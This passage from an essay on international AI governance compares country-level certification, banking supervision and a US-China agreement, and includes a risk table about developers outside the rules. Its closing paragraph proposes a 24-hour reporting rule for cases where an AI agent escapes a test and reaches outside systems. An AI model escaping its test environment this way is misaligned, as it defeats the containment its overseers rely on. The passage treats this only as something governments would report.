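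In the same year, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed something closer to nesting. An international organisation would certify countries instead of companies. Each country would regulate its own developers as it chose, provided it met the common standard, and members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. Banking has a looser version of this. Supervisors from 28 jurisdictions set common standards through the Basel Committee, and national authorities apply them. Those authorities sometimes fail, as Switzerland's did before Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, but no global bank inspector would have been acceptable to all 28 jurisdictions.

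### The one developer outside

One objection to any of these arrangements is that a single developer outside them could undo what they achieve. How much this matters depends on where the danger comes from.

Suppose five developers each have a 2 per cent chance a year of accidentally causing a disaster, and good rules cut each developer's chance to 0.2 per cent.

| Developers under the rules | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
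|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| Four of five | 2.8% |
| All five | 1.0% |

The outsider then accounts for most of the remaining risk, but the other four have still made the world much safer, so partial membership is well worth having to reduce accidents.

The objection is much stronger if the danger depends on the most capable model, because the members' restraint then only delays the danger. Denying the outsider chips and customers would lengthen the delay considerably if the outsider were a start-up in a small country, but much less if it were China, which has its own chip industry and a very large market.

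The top layer is less daunting in one respect, because nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China. An agreement between those two governments would cover most of the danger for now, without waiting for 190 others. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, needed every country because CFC factories could move. Epstein and colleagues make a similar point about greenhouse gases, where the United States and China could achieve a good deal together.

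Washington and Beijing could follow Rosenbacke and colleagues' advice and begin with one rule. Mengesha points to the International Health Regulations, which oblige countries to report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time. The two governments could likewise promise to tell each other within 24 hours when an AI agent escapes a test and reaches outside systems. Neither would have to open its companies' models to inspectors, the demand China is least likely to accept. Each would be tempted to hide an embarrassing case, and the rule would not slow AI development. But officials on both sides would learn whom to call and whether to trust the other's reports before they had to agree on anything harder.
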